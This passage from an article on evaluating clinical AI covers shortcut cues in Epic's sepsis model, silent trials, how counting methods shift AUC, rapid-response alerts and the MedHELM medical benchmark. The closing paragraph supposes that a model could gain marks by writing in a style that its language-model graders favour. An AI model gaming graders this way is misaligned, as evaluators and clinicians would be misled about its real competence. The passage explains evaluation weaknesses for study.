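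| Silent trial | catches it if the cue fails locally | misses it unless researchers check the timing |
| Monitoring after launch | can catch a cue that stops working | usually misses it |
| Removing or altering the cue | catches it | catches it |

Local validation is weaker if the hospital has also trained the model on its own records, as Epic now recommends, because it is then an in-distribution test. This matters less if the hospital uses the model only on its own patients and its practices don't change.

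In a silent trial, the model scores real patients but staff don't see the results, so its alerts can't influence the orders or the labels. Silent trials aren't always practical. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of Epic's model silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

Detecting a shared cue usually requires a test designed for it. For sepsis, the test is to discard every score produced after the first relevant order, as Kamran and colleagues did. This test needs little extra data because hospital records already include the time of each order, but someone has to suspect the cue first.

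### Problems that are not shortcuts

A model can also disappoint on the ward without using any shortcut. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran Epic's second version silently during 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. They analysed the same scores in three ways:

| How they counted | AUC |
| --- | --- |
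| One score per stay, the highest in the relevant period | 0.86 |
| Scores throughout the stay, judged by whether sepsis followed within eight hours | 0.62 |
| The same, with alerts muted for eight hours after each alarm | 0.53 |

The first method favors the model because, for patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignores false alarms from earlier in the stay. The second method is closer to what staff experience, and by that method the model produced about 24 false alarms for every true one.

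Muting is a common way to spare staff from repeated alarms, but an early false alarm can silence a correct one a few hours later. The model and its inputs stayed the same in all three analyses, so the differences between these AUCs don't come from a shortcut. Tuttle and colleagues used the standard version of the model, and training it on local data would probably have improved the results. In the four-system study, where every hospital had trained the model on local data, the AUC for individual scores was 0.75 to 0.85 when researchers looked 12 hours ahead.

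How staff respond to an alarm also matters. RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey connected another Epic score, the Deterioration Index, directly to the teams that rush to patients whose condition is worsening. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports 18% lower mortality. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes the result as an association, so other changes at the hospitals may explain part of it. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues say Google's eye-screening programme in Thailand failed, partly because the software couldn't handle poor-quality images and fragile local infrastructure.

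Benchmark scores for language models can be a poor guide to clinical use, partly because of what the benchmarks leave out. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) cites a finding that only 5% of evaluations of language models in healthcare used real patient records. MedHELM is meant to test a wider range of work. Its 37 benchmarks cover all 22 subcategories of a list of 121 medical tasks, which was drawn up for the project and refined with help from 29 clinicians. The subcategories include writing notes, answering patients' messages and assigning billing codes.

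The nine models tested on MedHELM are now dated, but their results show that scores on one kind of test are a poor guide to scores on another. The models scored 0.74 to 0.85 on writing clinical notes and 0.53 to 0.63 on administrative work. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked in the 86th percentile on general benchmarks but in the 44th on MedHELM.

MedHELM's broader coverage doesn't remove shortcuts. Fifteen of its 22 subcategories have only one benchmark, so an artefact in that benchmark could distort the whole subcategory's score. Keeping 14 of the datasets private doesn't prevent this, so MedHELM still needs the kinds of stress test described in the previous section.

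Three language models grade the open-ended answers, and their ratings agreed with clinicians' ratings about as well as clinicians' ratings agreed with each other (0.47 against 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). With agreement this low, a model could gain marks by writing in a style that graders like. The comparison covered only 56 answers, and none was part of a real patient's care.
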